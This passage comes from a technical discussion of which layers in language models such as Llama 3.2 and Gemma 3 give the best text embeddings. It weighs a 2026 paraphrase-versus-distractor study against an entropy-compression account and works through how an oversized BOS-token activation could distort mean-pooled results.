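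A more recent study, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026), also disputes where the best layers are. It tested whether a layer represents meaning or merely wording. Each test item has a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that repeats most of the words but changes the meaning. For a sentence about a motorcycle parked inside a building, the distractor puts the motorcycle outside. A layer succeeds if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The study tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models trained specifically for embeddings, on 125,000 such comparisons from one data set and 4,752 items from another.

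When Rizwan and colleagues represented each text by the average of its token vectors, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity on MTEB also dipped at intermediate depth, and the best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the very last. Performance was weakest at about 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, where entropy reached its minimum and began to recover. Meaning and wording separated cleanly only after entropy had started to rise. They conclude that the most compressed layers do not produce the best embeddings.

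This contradicts the compression account, but the massive activation may have affected their result too. They average over all tokens and do not mention leaving out BOS. Gahtan and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Gemma-3-12B, one of the models in this study, can be 11 times as long as the others. Suppose a sentence has ten ordinary tokens and its paraphrase has 14, all with vectors of length 1 in the same direction u. Without BOS, the distance between their averages is zero after each is scaled to unit length. A distractor with nine tokens in direction u and one at right angles to it, also of length 1, is 0.11 from the sentence.

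Adding a BOS vector of length 11 to each text, at right angles to all the other tokens, changes the distance to the paraphrase to 0.17 and the distance to the distractor to 0.09, so the layer fails the test. BOS is the same in every text, and including it in the average makes the result depend on how many ordinary tokens the text has. Distractors usually match the length of the original sentence better than paraphrases do. This error would be largest where BOS is longest relative to the other tokens and would fade as the entropy recovers, which is the pattern that Rizwan and colleagues observed. Their last-token results fit this explanation, because those success rates mostly stagnated or rose slowly over the same layers instead of dipping.

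However, averaging cannot explain everything they found. They also trained linear classifiers to identify a token from its own hidden state, and accuracy was lowest around the middle of the network. A test of word meanings in Gemma, again on individual tokens, showed a similar dip at intermediate depth. Neither test combines BOS with other tokens. Some information about individual words seems harder to read out with a linear classifier in the middle layers of these models.

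Low entropy does not seem to cause that weakness either. One of the two embedding models, a version of Gemma 3 in which every token can attend to every other, had a similar dip although its entropy stayed roughly constant across layers. The two studies ran their layer-by-layer embedding tests on different models, so they do not settle whether embeddings are generally best in the middle or near the end. Testing the layers on the intended embedding task, with BOS left out of any average, is a safer way to choose one than looking for the minimum of the entropy curve.
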